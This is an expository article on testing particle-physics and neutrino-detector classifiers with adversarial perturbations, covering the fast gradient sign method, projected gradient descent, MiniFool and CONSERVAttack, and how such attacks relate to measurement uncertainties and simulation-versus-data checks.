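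Supernova surveys have the same difficulty because astronomers mostly obtain spectra of bright objects. Of 401 DES supernovae with spectra that passed the light-curve cuts, Vincenzi and colleagues found only three, less than 1%, that were not Type Ia. Simulations predicted 6–8% for the full sample after the same cuts. All three had $P_{\text{Ia}}$ below 0.2, which is reassuring about bright contaminants but is weak evidence about the faint ones that dominate at high redshift.

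Background calibration has a similar limit. Physicists can use a control region to correct the amount of background and, with sidebands, its smooth dependence on mass, but they must then extrapolate to the region where they expect the signal. Nachman and Shimmin note that measurements of individual reconstructed objects constrain many of the uncertainties in this extrapolation, but that others, such as those in how quarks and gluons form hadrons, have mostly not been checked against data. Flek and colleagues see indications that uncertainties derived in control regions can be too small for neural networks.

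There is no real signal sample for an undiscovered particle. Physicists can calibrate the tagger on known particles that decay in a similar way, but its efficiency for the new particle still depends on simulation. An error in that efficiency would not affect any background check, but it could produce the false exclusion described above.

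## Testing single events against their measurement uncertainty

Once analysts know how much error a result can tolerate, they can begin by testing the classifier on simulated events, one at a time. An adversarial perturbation that flips a decision matters in this test only if the instrument could have produced it. A detector can easily mismeasure a jet's momentum by 2%, but physicists would notice if it were regularly off by 50%.

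### Two ways to search for a harmful change

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce a *loss function* $J(x,y)$, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the true class $y$ of an event with inputs $x$. A common choice is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs to raise the loss. Both use the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight (in training) or input (in an attack) increases.

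Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *fast gradient sign method* in 2014. The tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

A hypothetical classifier takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, computes the score $2a-b$, and accepts an event if the score is positive. It converts a score $z$ into a signal probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A signal event with $a=0.4$ and $b=0.5$ has a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57. The loss falls at a rate of 0.85 as $a$ increases and rises at a rate of 0.43 as $b$ increases, so the attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$, each by $\varepsilon=0.15$. The inputs become 0.25 and 0.65, the score drops to −0.15, and the classifier rejects the event.

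For a linear score like this one, no other change of up to 0.15 per input does more harm. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so a direction that is harmful at the start of the step may be harmless at its end. Stein (2021) points out in *Investigation of robustness of b-Tagging algorithms for the CMS Experiment* that an unlucky choice of $\varepsilon$ can even move the event to a point where the loss is low.

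*Projected gradient descent* reduces this problem by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the length of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any input that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge. If a momentum of 50 GeV may vary by 1 GeV and a step takes it to 51.2 GeV, the projection sets it to 51 GeV. (The method climbs the loss, and the word "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

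The result depends on where the search starts, so testers usually repeat the search from several random points within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images. The searches ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This suggests that a few restarts are enough to find a typical maximum, although the team could not rule out an isolated, much higher one. The images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so the finding may not hold for jets.

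Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, used both methods to train classifiers that pick out jets from Higgs bosons. They too note that projected gradient descent finds a local maximum of the loss, and that finding the true worst case is computationally infeasible with many inputs. More steps improve the search, but each needs a new gradient, so a 20-step attack takes roughly 20 times as long as a single step.

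### Limits that physics sets

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its inputs. An ordinary digital image, for instance, discards differences in brightness below 1/255 of the full range. In a particle detector, precision varies between inputs, so a single $\varepsilon$ for momenta in GeV and angles in radians would make no sense.

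Stein and colleagues dealt with the units by rescaling each input so that its standard deviation across the training jets was 1. A shift of $\varepsilon=0.05$ is then 5% of the spread among jets. That spread is not the measurement error, however. If momenta had a spread of 100 GeV, every jet could move by 5 GeV, which is 1% for a jet of 500 GeV and 17% for a jet of 30 GeV. The team therefore capped each shift at a quarter of the input's original value. If $d_i$ is the spread of input $i$, the size of its shift is

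$$\min\big(\varepsilon\,d_i,\; 0.25\,|x_i|\big)$$

Flek, Jungs and colleagues instead gave each input a measurement uncertainty $\sigma_i = f_i|x_i|$. The fraction $f_i$ was 2% for transverse momentum (the part perpendicular to the beam), 0.1% for angles, and 0.5% for a track's distance from the collision point. Their attack could change an input by at most three times its uncertainty, so a momentum of 50 GeV could change by up to 3 GeV. These limits are easier to defend, but a fractional uncertainty can be unrealistically small for values near zero. The zero of the angle around the beam is set by convention, and the detector measures a jet at 0.01 radians about as well as one at 3 radians, yet the formula gives the second an uncertainty 300 times larger. In one version of their attack, the team avoided vanishing uncertainties by treating any value below 1 as 1.

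Some inputs should stay fixed. A jet cannot have 7.05 tracks, so its track count should not change. Flek, Jungs and colleagues also kept electric charge fixed. The tagger that Stein and colleagues studied takes up to six tracks. When a jet had fewer, the team filled the empty slots with a placeholder just below the lowest genuine value. Shifting that placeholder would produce a number that is neither a placeholder nor a plausible measurement. Other inputs have a natural boundary. A sensor cannot record a negative amount of light, for example, so the tester can end the allowed range at zero.

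A real detector sometimes misses a track, which lowers the track count by one and replaces a set of measurements with missing-value codes. An attack that leaves counts and codes unchanged cannot produce this error, so the analyst has to test the classifier against it separately, for instance by deleting tracks from simulated jets.

### The effect on a jet tagger

In 2022, Stein and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to their 184-input tagger, which resembled those then in use at the LHC. They set aside a fifth of their about 11.5 million simulated jets for testing. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the 25% cap, the attack changed the input histograms only slightly, within the 10–20% by which simulation and real data typically disagree.

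The tagger's performance changed much more. Its AUC for separating b-jets from light jets fell from 0.946 to 0.883. At the threshold where 1% of light jets pass, the b-jet efficiency fell from 73% to 60%, which would require a scale factor of 0.82. An analysis that requires two b-jets would keep about two thirds of the expected events.

The team measured the two efficiencies at different thresholds. The attack also raises the scores of light jets, so keeping their acceptance at 1% requires a higher threshold. An experiment would normally keep its threshold fixed, so some of the damage would appear as extra background.

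An 18% loss of efficiency is also several times larger than the corrections that ATLAS typically measures for b-jets, which are below 5%. One reason is that the attack uses the true class of every jet, whereas the shifts caused by a misaligned detector cannot depend on which quark produced the jet. Stein and colleagues illustrated this with a larger shift and no cap. Tracks in b-jets tend to have positive displacements, and the attack moved them towards negative values while moving tracks in light jets towards positive ones.

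A simple control for interpreting such a result, described in Stein's 2021 thesis, is to move every input by the same $\varepsilon$ as in the attack, but in a random direction. If random shifts do little harm and the attack does a lot, the damage comes from how the attack coordinates the shifts, and the tester should ask whether any real fault could coordinate them that way. If both do similar harm, the tagger depends on more precision than the detector provides.

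Stein and colleagues also tested the tagger after each pass through the training data, computing a new attack each time. As training continued, the AUC rose on ordinary jets and fell on attacked jets. The least accurate version, from the first few passes, was the most robust. Developers usually keep the version that performs best on ordinary simulated jets, which here was also among the most vulnerable. Training on attacked jets greatly weakened this trade-off. Later results with tighter limits are less alarming. In 2026, Flek, Jungs and colleagues based their limits on measurement uncertainties and also constrained the sample as a whole, and three networks lost between one and three percentage points of efficiency.

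### MiniFool

The two methods above fix how far the inputs may move and then look for the most damage. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, describe an algorithm that weighs the size of the change against its effect. For each event, it minimises the cost

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i^a-x_i^0}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x^a)-g\big)^2$$

The first term is the distance between the original inputs $x^0$ and the altered inputs $x^a$, measured in units of their uncertainties $\sigma_i$ and averaged over all $N$ inputs. In the second term, $f$ is the network's score for the class it originally predicted and $g$ is the target score, usually 0. The constant $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms and is normally 1. A program adjusts the inputs in small steps until the weighted sum of the terms stops falling. If no change that is small relative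 to the uncertainties lowers the score, the event barely changes.

The algorithm needs only the class the network assigned to an event, so physicists can use it on recorded events whose true class is unknown.

To measure how robust a decision is, they repeat the minimisation with uncertainties $\sigma_i = s\,\sigma_i^0$, where $\sigma_i^0$ is the nominal uncertainty and $s$ is the *attack parameter*. Suppose that an event's score falls from 1 to 0 if every input changes by 20%, and that the nominal uncertainty is 10%. At $s=1$, this change adds $(20/10)^2 = 4$ to the minimised quantity and lowers the score by only 1, so the event keeps its class. At $s=3$, it adds only $(20/30)^2 = 0.44$, so the event flips. The increase and the reduction are equal at $s=2$. An event that flips at or below $s=1$ is fragile, and one that flips only far above it is robust.

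The parameter $s$ limits only the average squared shift across an event's inputs, so a single input can move much further. The minimized function is at most 1 for an unchanged event, so at the minimum this average is at most $\sigma^2$, about what random measurement errors would produce. Among 10,000 inputs, however, a single one could move by up to $100\sigma$. This happens to some extent in practice. Flek, Janik and colleagues show a simulated neutrino event that they attacked at $s=0.1$, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 1% in each pixel. The pixel with the least plausible change moved by about 22% of its brightness, or 2.2 nominal standard deviations. The attack therefore does not show that errors of 1% per pixel can flip this event.

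### Seven neutrinos in the Antarctic ice

The team developed MiniFool for IceCube, a detector made of 5,160 light sensors on 86 cables in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. The three types of neutrino are electron, muon and tau. At very high energies, almost all tau neutrinos come from beyond the solar system, because cosmic rays striking the atmosphere make very few of them. A tau neutrino that hits the ice can create a tau particle, which travels about 10–20 metres at the relevant energies and then decays. The collision and the decay each produce a burst of light, so the detector records two bursts close together, whereas an electron neutrino produces one.

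In *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube*, Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) turned the signals from three neighbouring cables into images, with sensor position on one axis and time on the other. Three networks trained on simulated events then selected seven candidates from 9.7 years of data, with an expected background of about 0.5. The team ruled out the absence of astrophysical tau neutrinos at five standard deviations.

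With so few events, each decision affects the result. If 0.5 background events were expected and there were no signal, seven or more events would occur by chance in about one in a million such experiments, and six or more in about 14 in a million. Losing one candidate would therefore weaken the result without overturning it, but losing several would weaken it seriously.

Flek, Janik and colleagues attacked the network that distinguishes tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. They set the nominal uncertainty at 10% of each pixel's brightness, which they say roughly reflects the experimental uncertainty, and left dark pixels dark. One of the seven candidates flipped at or below $s=1$. The other six flipped only near $s=10$, where the uncertainty is about as large as the signal. The team considers errors that large experimentally excluded. Simulated electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos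 typically flipped at $s \lesssim 1$, like the first candidate, while correctly identified tau neutrinos needed much larger values.

Finding one fragile event is consistent with an expected background of 0.5 events, but finding none would be too. With that expectation, a sample contains no background events 61% of the time and exactly one 30% of the time. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the fragile candidate is background.

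Abbasi and colleagues had already run their own tests, some with random changes that imitate known uncertainties and others with an attack that searched for the most influential pixels. The table lists these alongside the MiniFool results.

| Change to the data | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random brightness factors for single sensors, layers of ice or whole cables (Abbasi and colleagues) | 8,175 recorded background-like events | At most 2 in 100,000 trials moved an event into the signal region |
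| The same random factors | 7 candidates | About 3 in 1,000 trials moved a candidate out |
| Search for the most influential pixels | 7 candidates | One moved out, after an average change of at least 2.5% over all pixels |
| The same kind of search, with pixel uncertainties of up to 10% | 634 simulated electron neutrinos | One became a tau neutrino candidate |
| MiniFool with a pixel uncertainty of 10% (Flek, Janik and colleagues) | 7 candidates | One flipped |
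| MiniFool with a pixel uncertainty of about 100% | 7 candidates | The other six also flipped |

Each team found one vulnerable candidate, quite possibly the same one, but they judged its vulnerability differently. Abbasi and colleagues consider an average change of 2.5% well outside their uncertainties and conclude that the networks are robust. Flek, Janik and colleagues count a flip at 10% per pixel as a sign of a less robust decision. Both judgments can be reasonable if errors in individual pixels are fairly large but mostly independent, because a coordinated change across the image is then much less likely than a similar change in one pixel.

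The uniform 10% is also a rough choice. When a sensor's expected count is four photons, the recorded count typically varies by two, or 50%, through chance alone. Faint pixels can therefore vary by much more than 10%. They lie mainly at the edges of the light pattern, and Abbasi and colleagues found that the score is most sensitive at the leading and trailing edges. A better test would let faint pixels vary more than bright ones and allow some light to appear in pixels that were dark.

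### A stress test without physical units

Flek, Janik and colleagues also tried MiniFool on DeepJet, a CMS tagger with more than 600 inputs. They trained it on publicly available simulated jets and tested it on another million. Its AUC was 0.932 before the attack, almost unchanged at $s=0.0002$, and 0.887 at $s=0.0003$. By $s=1$ it had levelled off at 0.752.

The nominal uncertainties of DeepJet's many inputs are hard to determine, so the team put every input on a common scale and set its nominal uncertainty to 1. They warn that $s$ therefore has no physical meaning in this test, so the figure of 0.0003 does not mean that measurement errors of 0.03% can damage DeepJet. The results could still help to compare two versions of DeepJet, provided that both use the same inputs and scaling.

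The drop in AUC also cannot be compared directly with the one that Stein and colleagues found, because their attack used the true class and made wrong decisions worse. MiniFool pushes each jet away from its assigned class, and with two classes this corrects a jet that the tagger had misclassified. To save time, Flek, Janik and colleagues also allowed only ten steps per jet for the full sample, and a longer search might have found more harmful changes.

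### Do wrong decisions flip more easily?

MiniFool could identify wrongly classified events in real data if such events were always fragile. Flek, Janik and colleagues found that misclassified events were more fragile than correctly classified ones in all three of their applications. In the first, they compared about 200 correctly classified images of handwritten digits with about 200 misclassified ones, whose scores fell much faster as $s$ increased. The simulated IceCube neutrinos behaved the same way. For DeepJet, the team chose 200 jets that the tagger had called b-jets with a probability of at least 87%, half of them wrongly, and the correct decisions were again more robust.

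Research outside physics has produced similar findings. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) found that classifiers were wrong more often than expected on images where a small change was enough to flip the prediction. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) found that transforming images, for instance by mirroring them, made the classifier's scores fluctuate for misclassified images but not for correctly classified ones.

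A simple possible explanation is that events near the threshold are both easier to flip and more often misclassified. Flek, Jungs and colleagues found that most of the events their own attack flipped had scores near the threshold. If this were the full explanation, a scan of $s$ would add no information beyond the score itself.

The DeepJet comparison partly addresses this by requiring high confidence from both groups, but a probability of "at least 87%" covers a wide range. Before a network's output is converted into a probability $p$, its distance from an even decision is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 1.9 for a probability of 87%, 4.6 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.99%. If the correctly classified jets had higher probabilities within this range, they would be harder to flip for that reason alone. A more convincing test would pair each misclassified jet with a correctly classified one that has nearly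 the same score.

The samples are also small. A hundred wrong jets are enough to show a large difference between averages, but too few to rule out rare exceptions. Even if all 100 had flipped below some value of $s$, the 95% confidence limit would still allow up to 3% of wrong jets to be robust.

Flek, Janik and colleagues suggest that the method could make a selection purer. Suppose, using invented rates, that a cut on $s$ removed 90% of background events and 5% of tau neutrinos. IceCube expected 6.4 tau neutrinos and 0.5 background events, assuming one of its measured neutrino fluxes. The cut would leave 6.1 tau neutrinos and 0.05 background events, raising the purity from 93% to 99%. But it would remove, on average, 0.45 background events and 0.32 tau neutrinos, so a removed candidate would still have about a 40% chance of being real.

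To use such a cut, physicists would have to fix it before looking at the candidates, as IceCube did when it chose its original selection using simulation alone. They would also have to measure the cut's efficiency, which could differ between simulation and data just as the tagger's can. And they should compare the cut with raising the score threshold until the same amount of signal is lost. Raising the threshold takes almost no computing time, whereas MiniFool can take a few seconds per event. That is practical for seven neutrinos, but at two seconds each, a million jets would occupy one workstation for 23 days.

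### When inputs share an error

Many classifier inputs cannot change independently. Stein and colleagues gave their tagger both the properties of individual tracks and quantities calculated from them, and their attack shifted each input separately. Suppose a jet has three tracks with momenta of 10, 6 and 4 GeV, and another input is their sum, 20 GeV. An attack might raise each momentum by 5% and lower the sum by 5%. The tracks then add up to 21 GeV, while the tagger receives a sum of 19 GeV. No real jet can look like this, so a wrong decision about it gives no information about mismodelling. The tester can avoid the problem by attacking only the tracks and recalculating the sum after every step.

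Errors can also have a common cause. Dust in a layer of ice dims every sensor behind it, and a misaligned part of a tracker displaces many tracks together. Physicists describe such errors with a *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$, which contains the uncertainty of each input and the degree to which each pair varies together. Flek, Janik and colleagues note that the distance in MiniFool's cost can take this into account if it becomes

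$$(x^a-x^0)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x^a-x^0)$$

So far, the errors have been treated as independent, but correlations between them can change the result considerably. In the two-input example from the start of this section, the attack lowered $a$ by 0.15 and raised $b$ by 0.15. If both inputs have an uncertainty of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the squared distance is $1.5^2+1.5^2 = 4.5$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, they usually shift both inputs in the same direction, so the squared distance for the attack's opposite shifts rises to 45. Raising both inputs by 0.15 would give a squared distance of only 2.4. A test that ignores this correlation therefore makes opposite shifts look more likely than they are and shifts in the same direction look less likely.

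For small changes, physicists can calculate the worst case directly. If $g$ is the gradient of the score, the largest change in the score that any shift within one standard deviation can cause is

$$\sqrt{g^T\,\Sigma\,g}$$

This is the standard formula for propagating measurement errors to a calculated quantity. In the example, it gives 0.22 for independent errors and 0.12 for correlated ones. The event's score of 0.3 is therefore 1.3 standard deviations from the threshold in the first case and 2.5 in the second. This calculation can replace the attack if a network responds almost linearly within the measurement uncertainty, but an attack becomes useful when the response is strongly nonlinear.

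When an event has many inputs, a change can be small in every pixel and still be extremely unlikely overall. Suppose an attack moves 1,000 pixels by 0.3 standard deviations each, in a particular pattern of ups and downs. Each shift is well within the normal range. But if the errors are independent, the combined movement along that pattern is $0.3\times\sqrt{1000} = 9.5$ standard deviations, which would practically never happen by chance. The pattern is plausible only if some common cause produces it. Flek, Janik and colleagues calculated an overall probability of 1 from the individual pixel changes in one attacked event, but their calculation ignores the pattern of the changes.

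Abbasi and colleagues tested common causes more directly by dividing the sensors into 12, 15 or 20 layers and multiplying the brightness in each layer by its own random factor. They did the same for whole cables to imitate how ice transmits light differently in different directions. Their candidates rarely left the signal region, which is stronger evidence of robustness to faults in the ice model than an attack on independent pixels could provide. Random factors can miss the worst combination, but searching for it over 20 layer factors is far easier than over thousands of pixels, and every change found this way has a physical interpretation.

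In her 2023 follow-up paper, Stein proposes replacing the sign in the fast gradient sign method with the gradient itself, divided by its length. In the two-input example, $a$ would then move twice as far as $b$, because the score depends twice as strongly on $a$. This preserves the relative importance of the inputs to the network. Stein expects it to include correlations between inputs as well, but the gradient contains no information about which measurement errors occur together. That information has to come from studies of the detector.

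Attacks on single events also compute each event's shifts independently of the rest of the sample. Flek, Jungs and colleagues object that MiniFool can therefore shift an input in the same direction in every event and visibly distort its histogram. They expect realistic errors to scatter around zero. Random measurement errors do, but a miscalibrated momentum scale shifts all events in the same direction, and the histograms can help constrain the size of that shift.

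## Testing a whole sample while the usual checks still pass

Physicists compare histograms of many simulated and many real events because a simulated event has no individual real counterpart. These checks can miss differences that change individual events but leave the histograms nearly the same. An attack can search for such differences if its limits apply to the sample as a whole.

### A second network that alters jets

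Nachman and Shimmin first attacked individual jets. They took ten steps of the fast gradient sign method against their two classifiers of Z-boson jets, changing each particle's momentum by at most 1% and its angular coordinates by at most 0.01. The significance of a search fell by about 30% for both the low-level network, which reads up to 64 particles per jet, and the high-level one, which reads four quantities calculated from those particles. They considered this test too artificial because it altered only signal jets and did nothing to preserve the quantities that physicists can check.

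Their second attack uses another neural network, $g$. It takes a jet $J$ and returns an altered jet $g(J)$, with momenta changed by at most 2% and angular coordinates by at most 0.02. It cannot split particles or add new ones. The network trains with one loss for signal jets and another for background jets:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\ln\big(1-f(g(J))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{background}} = \lambda_f\big(f(J)-f(g(J))\big)^2 + \lambda_m\big(m(J)-m(g(J))\big)^2 + \lambda_p\big(p(J)-p(g(J))\big)^2$$

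Here $f$ is the classifier's score (1 for signal), $m$ is the jet's mass, $p$ is its transverse momentum, and the constants $\lambda$ weight the terms. The first loss falls as the score of a signal jet approaches zero. The second rises if the score, mass or momentum of a background jet changes. Once trained, $g$ applies the same rule to every jet without receiving the jet's label, so it could represent a fault that acts on both signal and background.

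Nachman and Shimmin then imitated the usual check. Physicists normally hide the data where they expect the signal until they have fixed the analysis, and compare simulation with data elsewhere, in a control region. In this test, the control region was the range of scores expected to contain less than 10% of the signal. Altered background jets stood in for real data and unaltered ones for simulation. To compare the two histograms, Nachman and Shimmin calculated $\chi^2$, which divides the difference in each bin by its statistical error, squares it and adds up the results. If the histograms differ only by chance, $\chi^2$ should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of bins.

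The chi-squared was 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom in the score, 25.0 for 40 in the momentum and 37.8 for 40 in the mass. Chance gives larger values 40%, 97% and 57% of the time, so none of the three plots would look suspicious. Yet at the threshold that looked best in simulation, the significance was about 25% lower than expected for the low-level network and about 15% lower for the high-level one. The high-level network relies heavily on the jet mass, which the attack had to leave nearly unchanged in background jets.

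Before the attack, the low-level network multiplied the significance of a search by up to about 2.5, and the other network by up to about 1.5. Losses of 25% and 15% would reduce these factors to about 1.9 and 1.3. The low-level network would still give physicists a more sensitive search, but they would overestimate its sensitivity by more.

Stopping the training early made the low-level network more robust. When it had only matched the performance of the high-level network, the attack hardly affected it. Further training tended to make it more susceptible, with exceptions for some random starting weights. Stein and colleagues later found the same trade-off between performance and robustness in b-jet tagging. Nachman and Shimmin suspect that the extra information that lets a low-level network outperform a high-level one is more sensitive to small changes. Conventional uncertainties show a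 similar pattern. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compared several top-quark taggers and found that the best-performing ones had the largest systematic uncertainties.

The background loss preserves the mass and momentum of each jet. This constraint is stricter than any real check, because physicists can only compare distributions. Nachman and Shimmin therefore suggested constraining large batches of jets, or even the whole dataset, and letting individual jets change more freely.

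### Shuffling the inputs

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple attack of this kind, the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. It starts with a finely binned histogram of each input over the whole dataset. For each event, it picks a set number of inputs at random and replaces each with a value drawn from that input's histogram. If the classifier's decision changes, the attack keeps the altered event; otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.

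The new values come from the original histograms, so the histograms barely change. The team measured the change with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If $p$ and $q$ are the fractions of events in each bin before and after the attack, and $m$ is their average, the distance is

$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}\right)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms that do not overlap. If two bins are equally full, moving 3% of all events from one to the other gives a distance of 0.02. For two particle-physics classifiers, with 8 and 87 inputs, the shuffle attack produced average distances of around 0.01. LowProFool, an existing gradient-based attack, typically produced distances two to ten times larger. Saala concludes in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics* that the shuffle attack would go unnoticed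 in comparisons of single variables.

Physicists would notice the attack if they also compared correlations between inputs. When the attack shuffles every input, it removes all of these correlations, including those that physical laws require, such as the relation between a particle's mass and the momenta of its decay products.

Repeated draws also make a high fooling ratio easy to reach. If a single draw had a 5% chance of changing the decision, at least one of 100 independent draws would change it for 99.4% of events. Such a success shows only that the classifier assigns some combination of ordinary values to the other class, as any useful classifier does.

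### CONSERVAttack

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, developed CONSERVAttack to preserve both the histograms and the linear correlations. They measure the change in correlations by comparing the matrix of correlation coefficients before the attack, $C$, with the one after it, $C'$:

$$\Delta_F = \frac{\lVert C'-C\rVert_F}{\lVert C\rVert_F}$$

The *Frobenius norm* $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The attack then works as follows:

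1. For each event, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and keep only its sign, which shows whether raising or lowering each input would do harm.
2. For each input, list possible shifts in the harmful direction, starting from a minimum size and increasing in equal steps.
3. For each possible shift, calculate what $D_{JS}$ and $\Delta_F$ would become for the whole sample.
4. Apply the shift with the lowest $\alpha D_{JS}+\beta\Delta_F$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. If every shift exceeds the limits on a single change, leave the input alone.
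5. Repeat up to ten times. Events whose class has already changed stay as they are but still count towards $D_{JS}$ and $\Delta_F$.

The quantity in step 4 contains no reward for fooling the classifier. All the candidates already point in a harmful direction, and the attack selects the one that is hardest to notice. Trying so many shifts is computationally feasible because changing one value moves one event between two histogram bins, so the program can update those bins instead of recounting the sample.

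Bechtle and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, training ten networks for each. The first task was to separate simulated Higgs boson events from background with a 30-input network, using data from a public competition. The average fooling ratio was 0.89, with $D_{JS}$ below 0.02 in all but one run and $\Delta_F$ below 0.2. The second task was to separate jets in top-quark-pair events from jets in W-pair events with an 87-input network. The fooling ratio was 0.675, with an average $D_{JS}$ of 0.045 and $\Delta_F$ of 0.182.

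The team acknowledges that there is no set threshold for converting these distances into a statistical significance, and judged the plots by eye. By a rough calculation, if two samples contain $N$ events each, a small distance $D_{JS}$ between their true distributions adds about $4ND_{JS}^2$ to the $\chi^2$ between them. With the 200 bins the team used for the Higgs task, chance alone gives a $\chi^2$ of about 199 ± 20. A distance of 0.02 would add 16 for samples of 10,000 events, which is within the chance variation, but 160 for samples of 100,000 events, which would be obvious.

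The alteration is easier to detect in the correlations. For the jet task, a $\Delta_F$ of 0.182 means that the root-mean-square change in the coefficients was at least 0.02, whereas chance shifts a coefficient by only about 0.003 in a sample of 100,000 events. The altered sample would therefore pass an inspection by eye, or a comparison that allows for the usual 10–20% disagreement between simulation and data, but it might fail a strict statistical test on a large sample.

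An attack would still be possible if the simulation and data agreed perfectly in every histogram and every pair of inputs. Suppose three inputs can each be high or low. The number of high inputs is always even in the simulation and always odd in the data, with the four possible combinations equally common in each. In both, each input is high in half of the events and each pair is high together in a quarter. But a classifier that accepts only events with all three inputs low will accept a quarter of the simulated events and none of the real ones.

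An attack is harder to hide when a classifier has few inputs, because the changes can't be spread as thinly as they can across 30 or 87 inputs. Bechtle and colleagues made a toy dataset with two inputs, in which signal events cluster around the centre of a plane and background events form a ring around them. They attacked only the background events and reached a fooling ratio of 0.354. Many of the events that moved to the centre came from near the two axes, probably because one of their coordinates was already close to zero. The attack visibly changed the histograms, although they kept their dip in the middle.

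The ring also shows the limits of linear correlation. Its two coordinates have a correlation coefficient of zero, yet they depend on each other, since an event far out along one axis must be near zero on the other. *Distance correlation* is zero only if two variables are fully independent. Bechtle and colleagues built a version of the attack that preserves it, but the computation needed to evaluate one shift grows as $d^2n^2$ for $d$ inputs and $n$ events, compared with $d$ for linear correlation. For 30 inputs and 1,000 events, these factors are 900 million and 30.

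The team therefore attacked only 1,000 Higgs test events, and ran the linear version on an equally small sample for comparison. The distance-correlation version had a substantially lower fooling ratio than the linear one. Both did worse than the original attack on the full sample, because each event has more influence on the histograms of a small sample.

Another variant is modelled on physicists' use of control regions. Bechtle and colleagues divided the Higgs events at the value of a reconstructed mass that best separates signal from background. The usual limits applied below that value, in the control region, while the attack could change events without limit above it, in the signal region. The fooling ratio was close to 1 in the signal region, noticeably lower in the control region and nearly 0.8 overall. In the control region, $D_{JS}$ was about 0.05 and $\Delta_F$ about 0.09.

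The result for the signal region is not very informative, because anyone can fool a classifier by changing its inputs without limit. A real fault is also unlikely to be tiny on one side of a mass boundary and huge on the other. The test would be more informative if the permitted change grew gradually with distance from the control region. The overall ratio is lower than the 0.89 of the original attack, which is odd because the original attack had tighter limits. The control region contains fewer events, which makes the attack harder and may explain part of the difference.

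### Keeping each event within its measurement error

Flek, Jungs and colleagues combined limits on the sample with limits on each event. As in the tests of single events, no input may move by more than three times its measurement uncertainty $\sigma_i$, which is 2% for a transverse momentum in the first two of their three tests. Within these limits, projected gradient descent maximises

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x^a,y) - \lambda_1\,\chi^2(x,x^a) - \lambda_2\,\langle z^2\rangle, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i^a-x_i}{\sigma_i}$$

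The first term is the classifier's loss for the altered inputs $x^a$ and true class $y$. The second penalises changes in the histograms. The third penalises the mean squared shift, and the team included it to favour small shifts scattered symmetrically around zero, like random measurement errors. The third term cannot enforce this symmetry on its own, because the mean square is 1 whether every input rises by one standard deviation or half rise and half fall by that amount. The histogram term has to discourage the uniform rise.

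The three tests use simulated collisions and different kinds of network. In the first, the network separates top-quark pairs from W pairs using 12 quantities per event. In the second, it separates quark jets from gluon jets using up to 50 tracks. In the third, it classifies events by whether their *missing transverse energy*, the momentum imbalance left by particles that escape detection, is above 60 GeV. For comparison, the team defined simple cuts, which are fixed thresholds on a few quantities. For example, an event counts as a top-quark pair if it has more than two jets, with the strongest above 60 GeV and the second above 40 GeV. The table gives signal efficiencies, with each network set to reject the same fraction of background as the cuts do on unaltered events.

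| Test | Network | Network, attacked | Simple cuts | Simple cuts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs against W pairs | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Quark jets against gluon jets | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.571 | 0.563 |
| Missing transverse energy above 60 GeV | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.405 | 0.401 |

The fooling ratios were 2–3%. The earlier counting example used this drop in efficiency from 0.600 to 0.580, which made the measured rate 3.3% too low. A second version of the attack, which also minimises the size of the change, lowered the same efficiency to 0.572.

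Flek, Jungs and colleagues conclude that simple cuts are largely unaffected. This is clearest in the first test, where the cuts' performance did not change, but they found only 39% of the signal, far less than the network found even under attack. For quark and gluon jets, the relative losses were similar, at 1.6% for the network and 1.4% for the cuts. The comparison also favours the cuts because the attack used the networks' gradients. An attack designed for the cuts would target top-quark events whose strongest jet is just above 60 GeV and lower that jet's value below 60 GeV. Within the same limits, this could be done to any such jet of up to 63.8 GeV.

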